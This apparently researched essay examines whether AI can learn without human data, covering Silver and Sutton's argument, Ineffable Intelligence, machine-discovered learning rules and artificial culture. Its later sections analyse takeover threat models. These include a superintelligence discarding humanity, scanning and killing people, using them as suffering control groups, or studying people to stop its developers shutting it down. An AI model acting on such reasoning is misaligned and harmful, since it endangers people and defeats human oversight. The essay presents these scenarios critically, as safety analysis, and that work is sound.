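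Silver and Sutton argue for the new kind of reward on the grounds that an AI trained on experts' opinions can't discover a strategy the experts fail to appreciate. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, professional commentators at first suspected that its 37th move was a mistake, but it turned out to be one of the best of the match. Training that rewarded moves experts liked would have discouraged it. They call this limit "impenetrable", which seems too strong. People can often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have come up with, such as a short proof, so the AI is limited by what its raters can recognise rather than by what they can do.

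Measured rewards have their own problem, since an AI may raise the measurement without doing what its user wanted. Silver and Sutton suggest combining several measurements and letting the user's satisfaction adjust the combination. Suppose a fitness assistant's reward is

*w*₁ × sleep + *w*₂ × exercise

with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. A plan that scores 4 for sleep and 9 for exercise earns 8.0, and a gentler plan that scores 8 and 6 earns 6.4. The assistant therefore recommends the first plan, and its user complains of exhaustion. If the complaint moves both weights to 0.5, the first plan earns 6.5 and the gentler one 7.0, so the recommendation changes. The assistant can learn a lot between complaints, but it still depends on a person to tell it when the reward is wrong.

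Silver and Sutton have good support for part of their argument. Imitation alone can't supply knowledge that nobody has, and AlphaGo and AlphaProof both started with human examples and got past them through practice. The rest of the argument is prediction. The essay contains no new experiment, and its chart of AI's successive eras is a sketch. Silver and Sutton say that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing" but give no measurement. They also believe that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a sufficient foundation for AI that learns through practice in medicine or climate science, but nobody has yet shown this working in those fields.

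### Ineffable Intelligence

A friend of Silver's registered Ineffable Intelligence in Britain in November 2025, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Silver became a director in January, after leaving DeepMind. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first round of investment in European history.

Silver promises more in some statements than in others. In The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he describes the goal as a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In an announcement by chipmaker NVIDIA, he says that researchers have largely solved the "easier problem" of building systems that know what humans know, and that the harder problem is to build systems that discover new knowledge. A system first trained on the whole internet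 could still discover new knowledge.

The promise to learn "without relying on human data" appears in Sequoia's *Ineffable Intelligence*, a short profile of the company by one of its main investors. Index Ventures' *The Superlearner* uses the same phrase, so it probably came from the company. Both firms call the planned system a "superlearner". The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI (2026), expects the company to go beyond the limits of human-generated data, which it could do even if it started with some of that data.

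Investors make the most dramatic claims. Index Ventures expects the superlearner, if it succeeds, to rediscover language, science and mathematics and then surpass them. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, promise "No pre-training. No imitation" and imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. As evidence, they say that removing human games raised AlphaGo's rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But AlphaGo Master, which started with human games, had a rating of 4,858, so most of the improvement came from other changes.

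The company had no product by September 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*. It did have a deal to use Google's data centres, which Stanciuc (2026) reported in June in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. It had also given six new recruits the title of cofounder, and three of them had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. AlphaStar did very badly without human games, so it isn't an encouraging precedent for learning from nothing. So far, the case for the superlearner depends on Silver's earlier programs, and those that used no human examples had a game's rules to learn from.

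### Is imitation a bad place to start?

Silver has compared human data to fossil fuel, which provided power quickly but is limited in supply, whereas a system that learns from experience can always produce more data. The comparison doesn't settle whether anyone could have built such a system without first using human data.

In a September 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He said it also has no goal in the world, so it has no way to tell whether it has said the right thing, and it can't learn from its mistakes while people are using it. Animals, he said, learn by trying things and seeing what happens. Patel raised Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic. Sutton replied that imitation is a small addition to the trial and error that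 humans share with other mammals, and that anyone who understood how a squirrel's mind works would be most of the way to understanding a human's.

Sutton and Henrich could both be right. The ability to imitate might be a small addition to an animal's brain, as Sutton thinks, and still account for nearly everything an adult knows how to do. If so, a squirrel-like learner would have most of the mechanisms behind human intelligence but very little of an adult's know-how.

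Sutton accepted that developers could, in principle, start with human knowledge and add experience later. But he objected that this has worked badly in practice, because researchers become attached to the human knowledge and neglect methods that would improve with more computing power. Because his objection is about how researchers behave, it gives a laboratory a reason to avoid human data even if the data would help the system learn.

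Patel published a reply about a week later, arguing that imitation and experience are complementary. Using the same fossil fuel comparison, he said that nobody could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels, so coal and oil were a necessary stage even though they can't last. He added that reinforcement learning had recently produced language models good enough for a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that these models had needed human text to get started. He acknowledged that AlphaZero, which learned without human games, did better than AlphaGo, but argued that using human games hadn't stopped AlphaGo from becoming superhuman.

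Patel also suggested that pretraining is already a form of reinforcement learning, with episodes one token long and a score for each guess. This makes the two methods look more alike than they are. When a model predicts a finished document, its guess has no effect on the next word, so training doesn't show what its choices would have caused, which was Sutton's complaint. Patel agreed with Sutton that today's models are poor at learning while in use.

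Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objected to Sutton's comparison with animals. A newborn zebra can run soon after birth, and it couldn't learn that by twitching its muscles at random until something worked. Most of that ability comes from evolution. On Karpathy's view, pretraining is a crude substitute for evolution, so a system without pretraining would start with much less than any animal does. He still thought Sutton's criticism was useful, because researchers might be neglecting other ways of building intelligence.

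EQT Ventures, another investor in the company, uses evolution to argue the opposite in *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence*. Evolution produced minds capable of mathematics without any intelligent beings to imitate. This is a good answer to the view that intelligence can only come from copying intelligence. It also counts against the strictest form of the claim that cultural knowledge is necessary, since human culture must itself have started from nothing. But evolution took billions of years and a planet full of organisms, and Silver needs an algorithm that requires far less time and trial and error.

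### Who builds the world?

A system with no human data still needs a source of experience. Huang and Lin describe the superlearner as learning in "a world built to teach it", and Fast AI Jobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* (2026) advertises that job at the company. If people write the simulations, their knowledge enters the system through the environment, as it did with the rules of chess.

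This matters most for the hope of deriving physics from first principles. A simulated universe obeys whatever equations its programmers put into it. If they use Newton's equations, a brilliant learner might rediscover Newton's theory, but no experiment there would reveal relativity. To find physics that the simulation's programmers don't know, the learner would need data from the real world. But it could find new mathematical theorems in a very simple simulated world, or without any simulation.

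Programmers can also let software generate the environments. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents in a 3D world where a program varied the landscape, the rules and the goals. By the end, each agent had practised on about 3.4 million different tasks and could make a reasonable attempt at games it had never seen, including hide-and-seek. Some agents seemed to experiment until they reached the goal. Nobody had demonstrated any of this to them, but people had chosen the building blocks that made up every task, such as ramps, coloured objects and goals like "stand near the purple cube".

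Someone also has to decide what to reward. One way to keep human choices out is to reward curiosity, by rewarding the system when it reaches situations it failed to predict. Yuri Burda and colleagues tried this in 2018 and found that agents made good progress in many Atari games without seeing the score. The researchers suggested that this worked partly because people design games so that players who make progress keep seeing new things. When the researchers put a television showing random pictures in a maze, agents that could change the channel tended to stay and watch, because they could never predict the next picture. Later methods try to reward improvement in the system's predictions instead, so that pure noise stops earning rewards.

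### Could trial and error produce language?

The direct approach, trying word sequences until one earns a reward, is hopeless if rewards are very rare. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^30 ten-word sequences, and a system that tried a billion a second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all. If only one sequence earned a reward, the system would learn almost nothing from each failure, as with the silent lock.

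Even when a task has many right answers, a system learns slowly if the only feedback comes at the end. In *Eric Jang*, a later episode of his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel notes that a language model may write over 100,000 tokens before learning whether its answer is correct. Basic reinforcement learning then has to work out which of those tokens helped. Each result gives a system one bit of information if it succeeds half the time, but only about 0.011 bits on average if it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Pretraining provides feedback on every token, which is one reason it is an effective way to begin.

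In 2021, Silver, Sutton and two colleagues proposed a more plausible route, which they called the "reward is enough" hypothesis. They suggested that an agent pursuing a simple reward in a rich enough world would learn whatever abilities helped it get that reward, including language. An animal that wants food might first benefit from an alarm call, then from a call that distinguishes snakes from eagles. Each step is useful by itself, so the animal would be rewarded along the way. The hypothesis is hard to test because it doesn't specify how long this would take or how rich the world would have to be.

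A group of people can create a language from almost nothing in a few decades, without copying an existing one. From the late 1970s, new schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who had no shared sign language. The children invented one, and younger pupils who arrived later made its grammar more regular. But these children had human brains, families who gestured to them, and each other. An AI with no other minds around it would have little reason to invent a language.

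### A learning rule discovered by machine

These hopes all depend on a better learning algorithm, and researchers normally design those by hand. In October 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at DeepMind, including Silver, reported in *Nature* that a machine had discovered one. Kahn reports that Oh will now run reinforcement learning at Ineffable.

A *learning rule* determines how experience changes an agent. A human designer usually decides what the agent should predict and the target each prediction should move towards, such as the actual result of a game in AlphaGo Zero. Oh's team gave most of this job to a second network, the *meta-network*. Its input is a stretch of the agent's experience, including rewards and predictions, and its output is a set of targets for what the agent should do and predict. Some of the predictions had no meaning assigned in advance, so the search could determine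 how they were used.

The search repeats these steps:

1. Many agents play different games, each learning from the targets that the meta-network sets.
2. The system measures how much reward the agents earn after learning.
3. It calculates how a small change to each of the meta-network's parameters would have affected that reward.
4. It changes the parameters in the direction that would have earned more.

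Step 3 uses the chain rule from calculus. If *η* (eta) stands for the meta-network's parameters, *θ* for an agent's parameters and *J* for the reward the agent earns, then

d*J*/d*η* = d*θ*/d*η* × d*J*/d*θ*

The first term on the right is how the rule affects what the agent learns, and the second is how what it learns affects its reward. Agents regularly restart from scratch during the search, because a good rule has to work for untrained agents too.

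Oh's team searched on several sets of games and tested the resulting rules on others:

| Where the search took place | How the rule did elsewhere |
|---|---|
| 57 simple grid worlds | Much worse on Atari games than the rule discovered on Atari |
| 57 Atari games | Beat leading human-designed rules on ProcGen, a set of 16 games with generated levels, and would have come third in a NetHack competition with over 40 teams |
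| The Atari games, ProcGen and 30 tasks in a 3D world | Better than the Atari rule on Crafter, a survival game like a 2D Minecraft |

The rule discovered on Atari also beat the leading human-designed rules on the Atari games, including the one MuZero uses. The NetHack result is more impressive, because NetHack is a long and complicated dungeon game very unlike Atari. The top teams in that competition used knowledge of the game to divide it into smaller goals, and Oh's agent had no such help.

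The search took about as much play as three ordinary training runs on the Atari games, far less than researchers use to try out ideas by hand. The results improved as the search included more environments and more complicated ones. This is the best evidence so far that a machine can improve the learning algorithm itself. It also suggests an answer to Karpathy. Evolution is a slow outer process that prepares animals to learn quickly, and the search for a learning rule does something similar without human text.

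The discovered rule is far from one that could learn physics or language. People designed the outer search, the network structure and some conventional parts of the rule, such as predicting future reward. They also supplied the environments, which were games that people had designed to be learnable, with scores that show whether the player is improving. The agents also needed a lot of experience. The standard Atari test allows 200 million frames per game, or about 930 hours of play, while the human scores used for comparison come from a tester who practised for about two hours. The search optimised the reward agents earned in games, and nobody has shown that this approach can find a rule that learns from as little data as a child does.

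### Culture without people

Henrich's argument implies that a learner needs culture, but not that the culture has to be human. A population of AI systems might build up its own culture, as our ancestors did. To do that, the systems would need to copy each other, improve on what they copied and probably communicate.

In 2023 Avishkar Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind showed that an agent can learn to imitate through reinforcement learning. They placed it in a hilly 3D world with coloured spheres, where it earned rewards for visiting the spheres in the right order. The order changed from one world to the next, and the agent wasn't told what it was. Another character, the expert, knew the order and walked the correct route. The agent got no reward for copying, but it learned to follow the expert because that was easier than guessing.

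The researchers sometimes made the expert disappear, so the agent had to remember the route and continue alone. They also trained it to predict where the other character was, which helped it focus on that character, and adjusted the difficulty of the worlds as it improved. After training, the agent could learn the route in a new world from a single demonstration. It could also copy a human player, although its training had included no human data.

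This supports Sutton's view that imitation can develop from trial and error. But the expert was a program that people had written and given the right answers. The experiment shows how a system could learn to absorb existing culture, but not where the first useful knowledge would come from.

Jonathan Cook and colleagues dealt with that part in 2024. Their agents learned across generations, with each new agent observing a member of the previous generation while also exploring for itself. The tasks included remembering a sequence of digits, visiting goals in the right order and finding a short route between several cities. The researchers tried two forms of accumulation:

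- In one, agents that had already learned how to learn passed on facts about a new situation, such as which goal comes first. Each agent kept what it found out in its short-term memory.
- In the other, each generation was a new, untrained network. It spent part of its training alongside a trained predecessor, then had to manage alone.

In both cases, later generations did better than earlier ones, and better than a single agent with as much experience as all the generations combined. This is a small-scale version of what Henrich describes. The result also gives AI developers a reason to use generations even though AI systems don't die. A network that trains for a long time can get stuck in habits it formed early, while a new one can learn what its predecessor discovered without inheriting those habits. Pope points out that developers can copy a trained system, but an exact copy lacks this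 advantage because it has the same habits.

Cook's team also found that the balance between copying and exploring mattered. Trusting their predecessors saved the agents time, but if they learned to rely too heavily on a skilled model, they explored less and had little to add. Too much trust could also lead them to repeat their predecessors' mistakes.

These generations fall well short of cumulative culture as Muthukrishna and colleagues define it, where an individual alone would have almost no chance of matching the group. A single agent with more time or a better algorithm could probably find the best route between a few cities. The agents also have nothing more to discover once they know the right order, whereas a human invention often makes further inventions possible. A better knife helps people carve a better boat, which can take them to new fishing grounds. An artificial culture would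 need a world where discoveries lead to further discoveries in this way, and someone would have to build that world or connect the agents to the real one.

Research on communication has followed a similar pattern, with quick success on small problems. The usual test is a signalling game based on an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. One agent sees an object and sends a symbol, and the other must use the symbol to pick out the object. Both earn a reward if the choice is right. At first the symbols are random, but whenever a symbol leads to the right choice, training makes both agents more likely to use it that way again. After enough rounds, they have a working code that nobody taught them.

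The codes are usually very unlike human language. In 2017 Satwik Kottur and colleagues tested agents on 64 objects that combined four colours, four shapes and four styles. A person would probably invent a word for each colour, shape and style, making 12 words. When the agents had plenty of symbols, they tended to give every object its own label. This code worked well for the objects they had practised on but badly for new combinations. The agents developed a more systematic code only when the researchers cut the number of symbols and stopped one agent from remembering earlier parts of the conversation.

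The symbols may not even refer to objects. Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni studied agents that had learned to communicate about photographs and found that the agents could use the same code just as successfully for images of random noise. The agents had apparently been describing low-level patterns in the pixels, even when they used a symbol that looked like a word for "dog".

Passing a code on to new learners can make it more systematic. In 2019 Fushan Li and Michael Bowling regularly replaced the listening agents with untrained ones, so the speakers had to keep teaching their code from the beginning. Codes with a regular structure are easier to learn, so the agents' codes became more structured. Something similar seems to have happened in Nicaragua as new children joined the schools. But the agents were still naming simple objects with a few symbols, and nobody has yet shown such a code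 growing into one that agents could use to explain how to build a kayak.

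## Would an advanced AI still have reason to study living people?

An AI that developed its own language and culture would not need human teachers, but it might still want to learn about people. Some people are reassured by the claim that an AI would need living people as a source of information, because it would then have a reason to keep us alive.

### Why an AI might keep people around

The general idea dates back to at least 1863, when the writer Samuel Butler predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) explains that he thought the machines would probably treat us kindly, because they would still rely on us to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring.

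In 2012 Kaj Sotala asked for examples of "they will need us" arguments, which hold that AI is no great danger because it will always need something humans have. He wanted them for a survey that he and Roman Yampolskiy later published as *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), and he had found very few in print. Someone who had interviewed the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge replied that Vinge had suggested people would be useful as a backup, since they would eventually build new machines if all the old ones disappeared.

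Another contributor thought a superintelligence would study its own origins to learn what aliens might be like. Aliens could be dangerous, and human history would be an important clue to how intelligent species develop. Even an AI that cared only about making gold atoms would therefore have a reason to preserve that history. The contributor guessed that humanity would remain informative for billions of years, but did not expect every superintelligence to reason this way.

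In *AI Needs Us?*, Dekan expects that an AI eager to learn would keep people around because it can't simulate them perfectly. Elon Musk has based a safety plan on a similar idea. When he launched his AI company, xAI, he said he wanted to build a "maximally curious" AI. His reason was that, to a superintelligence, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). In February 2026, he told Patel that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. He said that eliminating people would free up enough material for only a few more robots, and the AI would lose "the information associated with humanity". He added that this wasn't certain and that his AI might not keep to its mission.

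### The argument as four premises

Butler and Vinge expected machines to need human labour. The arguments about information need something like these premises:

1. The AI values information about people.
2. Existing records do not contain that information.
3. No other source would provide it more cheaply.
4. Getting it requires many people living freely.

If all four are true, the AI has a reason to let many people live freely. But it might have a stronger reason to use the same land, materials and energy for something else.

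### Would the AI want the information?

Dekan assumes that a superintelligence will already have achieved most of its instrumental goals, the things it wants only in order to get something else. Its main remaining interest might then be learning. He also says knowledge gives an AI power, but an AI that had already achieved those goals would have little use for more power.

*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* distinguishes between wanting the truth because it helps you make predictions and wanting it for its own sake, as a child who loves dinosaurs does. An AI with only a practical interest in the truth would study people for as long as that helped it do something else. An AI that loved knowledge for its own sake might study them for longer, but it might also prefer other subjects.

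Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, doubt that a superintelligence would be curious in this second way. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that chess programs win without feeling dedicated to the game. An AI could similarly form and test hypotheses without feeling fascinated. They may be underestimating how much a model trained on human writing would pick up human interests, but nobody knows whether those interests would survive as the model became far more capable.

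A commenter objected that, by Dekan's argument, an AI that wanted as much knowledge as possible should build ever larger computers to calculate digits of pi, since the only way to know more digits is to keep computing them. The commenter added that the AI could use the atoms in our bodies as material. Dekan replied that an AI can't become superintelligent unless it values learning about increasingly complex things, so it would rather study people than pi.

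This reply depends on how the AI measures complexity. Dekan uses the length of the shortest program that produces something. By that measure, a human life is very complex and pi is very simple, because a short program can produce all its digits. But random noise is even more complex than a human life. The blogger Scott Alexander raises this problem in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), where he imagines an AI that wants to replace people with noise. He also imagines an AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest if the solar system were empty.

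Dekan and Musk both need an AI that is more curious about people than about noise, pi or empty space. Such an AI is possible, but Alexander argues that developers couldn't tell from an AI's behaviour in training whether they had built one. An AI with any of these definitions of curiosity might explore lost cities and distant moons while it was too weak to do anything drastic.

### Records and simulations

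Existing records leave out most of what people have thought and done. A superintelligence might fill many of the gaps by scanning everyone's brain and body once. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious AI would do this, kill the people it had scanned, and use the scans to run simulations. Yudkowsky and Soares also think an AI that cared about history might keep a record of us rather than keep us alive. The danger of model collapse gives developers a reason to save the human text they already have, but not to study living people.

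However, no record can contain what people haven't done yet, and Dekan's argument is most persuasive on this point. He thinks human society is probably *computationally irreducible*, meaning there is no shortcut to finding out what it will do. He accepts that a rough model would be enough for routine purposes. But it might miss a small invention or cultural shift that later had large effects, much as a tiny error ruins a long-range weather forecast.

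If he's right, no simulation could predict which songs people will be singing in 2100. Observing people today wouldn't let the AI predict that either, so it would have to wait until 2100 and listen. Waiting is worthwhile only if the AI cares about what these particular people do, rather than what people in general are like. A simulation can provide general knowledge without matching real events. Scientists can learn how hurricanes form from a weather model, even though it can't predict where one will strike next year.

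The commenter's claim that an AI would need people only until it had calibrated its simulations leaves open how the AI would know when it had finished. Dekan doubts that it could ever know. Another reply in the same discussion agreed that even a good simulation has to be checked against the original. This gives the AI a reason to keep some people for a while, and perhaps to keep checking its simulations against them if people go on changing.

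Dekan also borrows an ethical problem from the novelist Iain M. Banks. A simulation accurate enough to be useful might contain conscious people, and turning it off would kill them. But this would deter only an AI that cared about simulated people. Such an AI would presumably care about real people too, so it would already have a reason to spare them, whether or not it could learn from them.

### Would anything teach it more?

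Patel asked Musk whether humans are the most interesting collection of atoms, and Musk answered that we are more interesting than rocks. Patel replied that we may not be as interesting as what an AI could turn us into. One of Dekan's commenters argued more generally that nobody designed humanity to be interesting, so a superintelligence that wanted something interesting could probably design something better.

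In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares use an AI that loves symmetry to explain the mistake they see here. Such an AI wouldn't need to keep people for their roughly symmetrical bodies or the many wheels they make, because it could rearrange the same atoms into far more symmetrical objects or build factories that produce wheels more efficiently. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they apply this reasoning to truth and conclude that happy, free people are an inefficient way to produce it.

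Musk's best answer is that humanity adds variety, since it is unlike anything else an AI could study, while another identical robot would teach the AI almost nothing. Patel pointed out that an AI could make a million different kinds of robot. None of them would have evolved naturally, though, which could matter to an AI that wanted to understand aliens. Participants in the 2012 discussion suggested other ways to learn about evolved minds, such as studying other animals or raising small groups of people under different conditions. An experimenter could try many variations, whereas human history happened only once.

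An AI that valued variety might therefore have reason to keep some humans, as a museum keeps specimens of each beetle species, but not necessarily all eight billion.

### How many people, and how free?

The number of people an AI would need to study depends on what it wanted to know. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate what share of a population holds a belief to within about one percentage point. A reply to *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an essay that asks a future AI to spare us, accepts that some of the essay's arguments are reasons to keep some humans, but not that they require anything close to our present numbers.

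Rare events, which Dekan emphasizes, are a better reason to keep a large population. If one person in a million has an important new idea each year, a group of 10,000 will produce one per century on average, while eight billion people will produce 8,000 a year. An AI studying world wars or global markets would also need a large society to observe, unless it could simulate one well enough.

Leaving people free is harder to justify. An AI that wanted to know how people behave when left alone would spoil its results by interfering, but experiments usually reveal causes better than observation does. Alexander suggests that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. An AI might also give people only the appearance of freedom. One reply to Dekan describes thousands of planets where real people live ordinary lives under a partly artificial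 sky.

### A worked example

Even if people are informative, an AI may eventually learn most of what it wants to know from them. The following numbers are invented, and are meant only to show how the trade-off works. Suppose that the first year of observing humanity is worth 100 points to an AI, and that the value of a further year halves every 50 years. After *t* years, another year is worth

100 × 2^(−*t*/50)

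Leaving people the resources they need prevents the AI from doing something else worth 10 points a year. This cost never changes.

| Years observed so far | Value of the next year | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| 150 | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 6.25 | 10 | −3.75 |

The value falls to 10 after about 166 years. If the AI cared about nothing else, it would then take the resources back. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

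| Change to the example | When the AI stops |
|---|---|
| The cost is 0.01 instead of 10 | After about 664 years |
| The value of a further year levels off at 8 | After about 276 years |
| The value of a further year levels off at 12 | Never |
| The cost also halves every 50 years | Never |
| A free simulation provides 95% of the information | Immediately |

Musk emphasises how little an AI would gain by eliminating us, but in this example, keeping people with a thousandth of the resources only delays the point at which studying them stops being worthwhile by about 500 years. Dekan in effect assumes that the value of studying people levels off above the value of the resources they use, because people will always do something unpredictable. His conclusion follows if that is true, but he gives no reason to think the surprises would be worth more than the resources. The contributor who spoke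 of billions of years expects the value to fall extremely slowly. If it halved every billion years, the AI would keep observing people for about 3.3 billion years.

The last row most weakens the living-source claim. If a simulation provided 95% of the information, living people would provide the other 5 points in the first year, which is already less than they cost. The simulation wouldn't have to be perfect, as Dekan's argument suggests, but only good enough that the remaining information was worth less than it cost to get.

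Keeping people alive might take only a tiny share of the energy available to an AI that could collect most of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* that eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts of food energy, at 100 watts each. People also need sunlight for crops and a stable climate. Earth receives roughly 200,000 times as much power from the Sun as their bodies use, but that is still only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that needing so little energy doesn't give the AI a reason to provide it, just as most people could easily feed the nearest anthill but don't.

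The example also leaves out uncertainty about the future. An AI that killed all humans might later discover that it had needed them. A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, writing as an AI that cares nothing for humans, considered whether this possibility was enough reason to keep them alive. *Message to Any Future AI* argues that preserving humans is in the interest of even an AI that only wants to make paper clips.

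Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that the AI will need living people for something worth 3,000 points. Keeping them is then worth an average of 15 points a year, more than the 10 it gives up to do so. But the AI might be able to prepare for that need with fewer resources by keeping a small population, or stored DNA and good records.

### Being useful and being well treated

An AI could need people and still treat them terribly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to how people treat chickens. People have no more efficient way to get eggs, so they keep huge numbers of hens, many of them in miserable conditions. Farmers have also bred some chickens to grow so much breast meat that the birds can't walk. The people who campaign for better treatment do so because they care about chickens, not because they want more eggs.

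Butler's comparison between people and horses is less comforting than he intended, because useful animals can stop being useful. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economic historian Gregory Clark on working horses in Britain, whose numbers peaked at 3.25 million in 1901. By 1924 engines had replaced so many that fewer than two million were left. Horses could still do the work, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

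Musk said people have created protected areas for chimpanzees when they could have exterminated them. Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, and Musk said he thought an AI with the right values would want human civilisation to expand. Scientists have studied chimpanzees in the wild and have also kept them in laboratories for medical experiments. They wanted information in both cases, so that motive alone doesn't determine how the animals live.

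For this reason, some people think appeals to an AI's self-interest could make things worse. One commenter on the essay addressed to a future AI worried that such arguments reduce the risk of extinction by increasing the risk of enormous suffering. A participant in the 2012 discussion noted that an AI studying us to predict aliens wouldn't need to give its subjects long or pleasant lives.

### Predicting and persuading people

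An AI has a more ordinary reason to study people when its plans depend on what they do, whether it is selling insurance, negotiating a treaty or trying to stop its developers from shutting it down. It can't learn enough about people by practising against itself, as the Diplomacy programs showed. Old records aren't enough either, because people change their opinions, elect new leaders and invent slang.

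A better learning algorithm would let the AI learn more from each conversation, but the AI still couldn't deduce what a particular customer decided this morning. In the example, the value of another year of observation would level off above zero, because people would keep creating new facts that the AI needed. This version of the living-source claim is the easiest to believe because it doesn't require the AI to be curious.

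An AI's need to understand people protects them less than it seems to, because it lasts only while people can help or hinder the AI. If the AI could run and defend its own factories and power stations, it could achieve many goals without predicting anyone's behaviour. What it learned from studying people might even help it reach that point. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that AI systems with a deep understanding of human psychology could spread values that give the systems more power, whatever the effect on human well-being.

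## What does the answer change for AI safety?

If an AI stopped depending on people, they would lose much of their influence over it. Where the AI's ability came from would partly determine how much warning people got, what the AI wanted, and whether anyone could follow its reasoning.

### Could one system suddenly pull ahead?

If ability consists mostly of accumulated knowledge, a single laboratory would find it hard to get ahead of the rest of the world, because it would have to gather or rediscover what everyone else knows. If ability comes mostly from the learning algorithm, one improvement could make a system better at almost everything at once. This is why Hanson and Yudkowsky cared so much about whether content or architecture matters more. The first case is only partly reassuring, because any laboratory can cheaply train a system on published knowledge. Only knowledge that is secret,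 unwritten or undiscovered would hold a laboratory back.

People who expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities often point to our own species, which went from stone tools to spacecraft very quickly by evolutionary standards. In a written conversation in late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether AI would do something similar. Ngo had once found the comparison fairly convincing, but he changed his mind because he thinks our rapid rise came partly from a sharp cultural shift that AI training won't repeat. A language model starts with the culture that our ancestors had to build up from almost nothing.

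*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* also argues that chimpanzees lack a range of small adaptations that would direct their intelligence towards learning useful skills. If so, the gap between chimpanzees and humans may reflect what evolution happened to select for rather than how steeply ability rises with a better brain. An online discussion, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, points out that if evolution simply missed an opportunity, many species should benefit from a little more culture without any other change. The Cultural Brain Hypothesis simulation instead suggests a real threshold, since culture took off in it only when copying was very accurate. But developers can copy a trained system exactly, so AI has already passed that threshold.

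Yudkowsky replied that AI will have advantages our ancestors lacked. Human brains "don't scale and mesh", but developers might run more and more of an AI. Ngo objected that it was hard to improve a neural network's answers by giving it more computing power while it ran. Yudkowsky thought this limitation would push people to invent better designs, and he was right. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, so that extra computing power produces better answers. However, this didn't put one laboratory far ahead of the others. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

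Yudkowsky also expects AI to have some strange thresholds of its own, as humans did with culture. Ngo answered that AI's effects should be more gradual because people will do whatever it can't yet do. Our ancestors had no other intelligent species to do what they couldn't. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but he expects AI to have little effect on economic output until it is powerful enough to bypass the human economy. If he's right, a small effect on output doesn't mean there is plenty of time left.

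### The culture overhang

A *culture overhang* is a stock of recorded knowledge that AI systems can read but can't yet use well. For example, GPT-3 could read a book about biases in human thinking without starting to check its own reasoning for them. The worry is that a system slightly better at using what it reads might suddenly be able to tell good ideas from bad ones, combine them, and use everything already written.

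Suppose a project depends on ten scientific claims, and published papers disagree about each one. A system that picks the right side 60% of the time will get all ten right in 0.6% of projects. A system that picks the right side 95% of the time will get all ten right in 60% of projects, about 100 times as often. Now suppose human experts settle five of the claims. The weaker system's success rate rises to 8% and the stronger one's to 77%, so the stronger one succeeds only about ten times as often. Ngo's gap-filling would make progress smoother by shrinking the relative advantage of better systems in this way.

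A slowdown could also follow the overhang. People have spent centuries finding explanations and notations that suit human learners. If AI learns in a similar way, it might absorb this material quickly and then progress more slowly, because nobody has worked out explanations and notations for what comes next.

Language models have become better at using human knowledge over several years, from GPT-2 in 2019 to today's models, rather than suddenly becoming able to use all of it. This gradual progress favours Ngo's view. Some skills have improved abruptly, though, as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores between March and September 2026 showed. And if even some of OpenAI's new theorems hold up, models have gone beyond what people know.

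Mathematics may be a poor guide to the rest of science. In 2021 Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out like Go, which programs mastered with shallower thinking than many people had expected. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science. He thought that inventing a new technology requires new concepts in areas where a system can't practise on a billion simulated examples.

### A brain-like algorithm

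All this evidence comes from language models, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects the jump to come from something else. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses roughly the same learning algorithm throughout and starts out more or less random. The algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, but it enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets, and nobody has worked out how.

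Byrnes thinks a system with a better learning algorithm would need little human data, because it wouldn't learn by imitating text. It would learn from people as a child does, by noticing that it hasn't understood something and asking. He adds that a language model that had never seen grammatical text would not start producing it, unlike the children who invented Nicaraguan Sign Language.

Byrnes compares this system to AlphaZero, which had to work its way up to human level but then needed little extra work to go far beyond it. His guesses are dramatic:

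| | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Hardware for training | About one gaming graphics chip |
| Training time | A couple of weeks |
| Research needed to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for that research | 0 to 2 years |

If these guesses are right, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, and governments that monitored only the largest data centres would miss most of them. Safety researchers would also have to finish their work while the new approach still looked unimportant.

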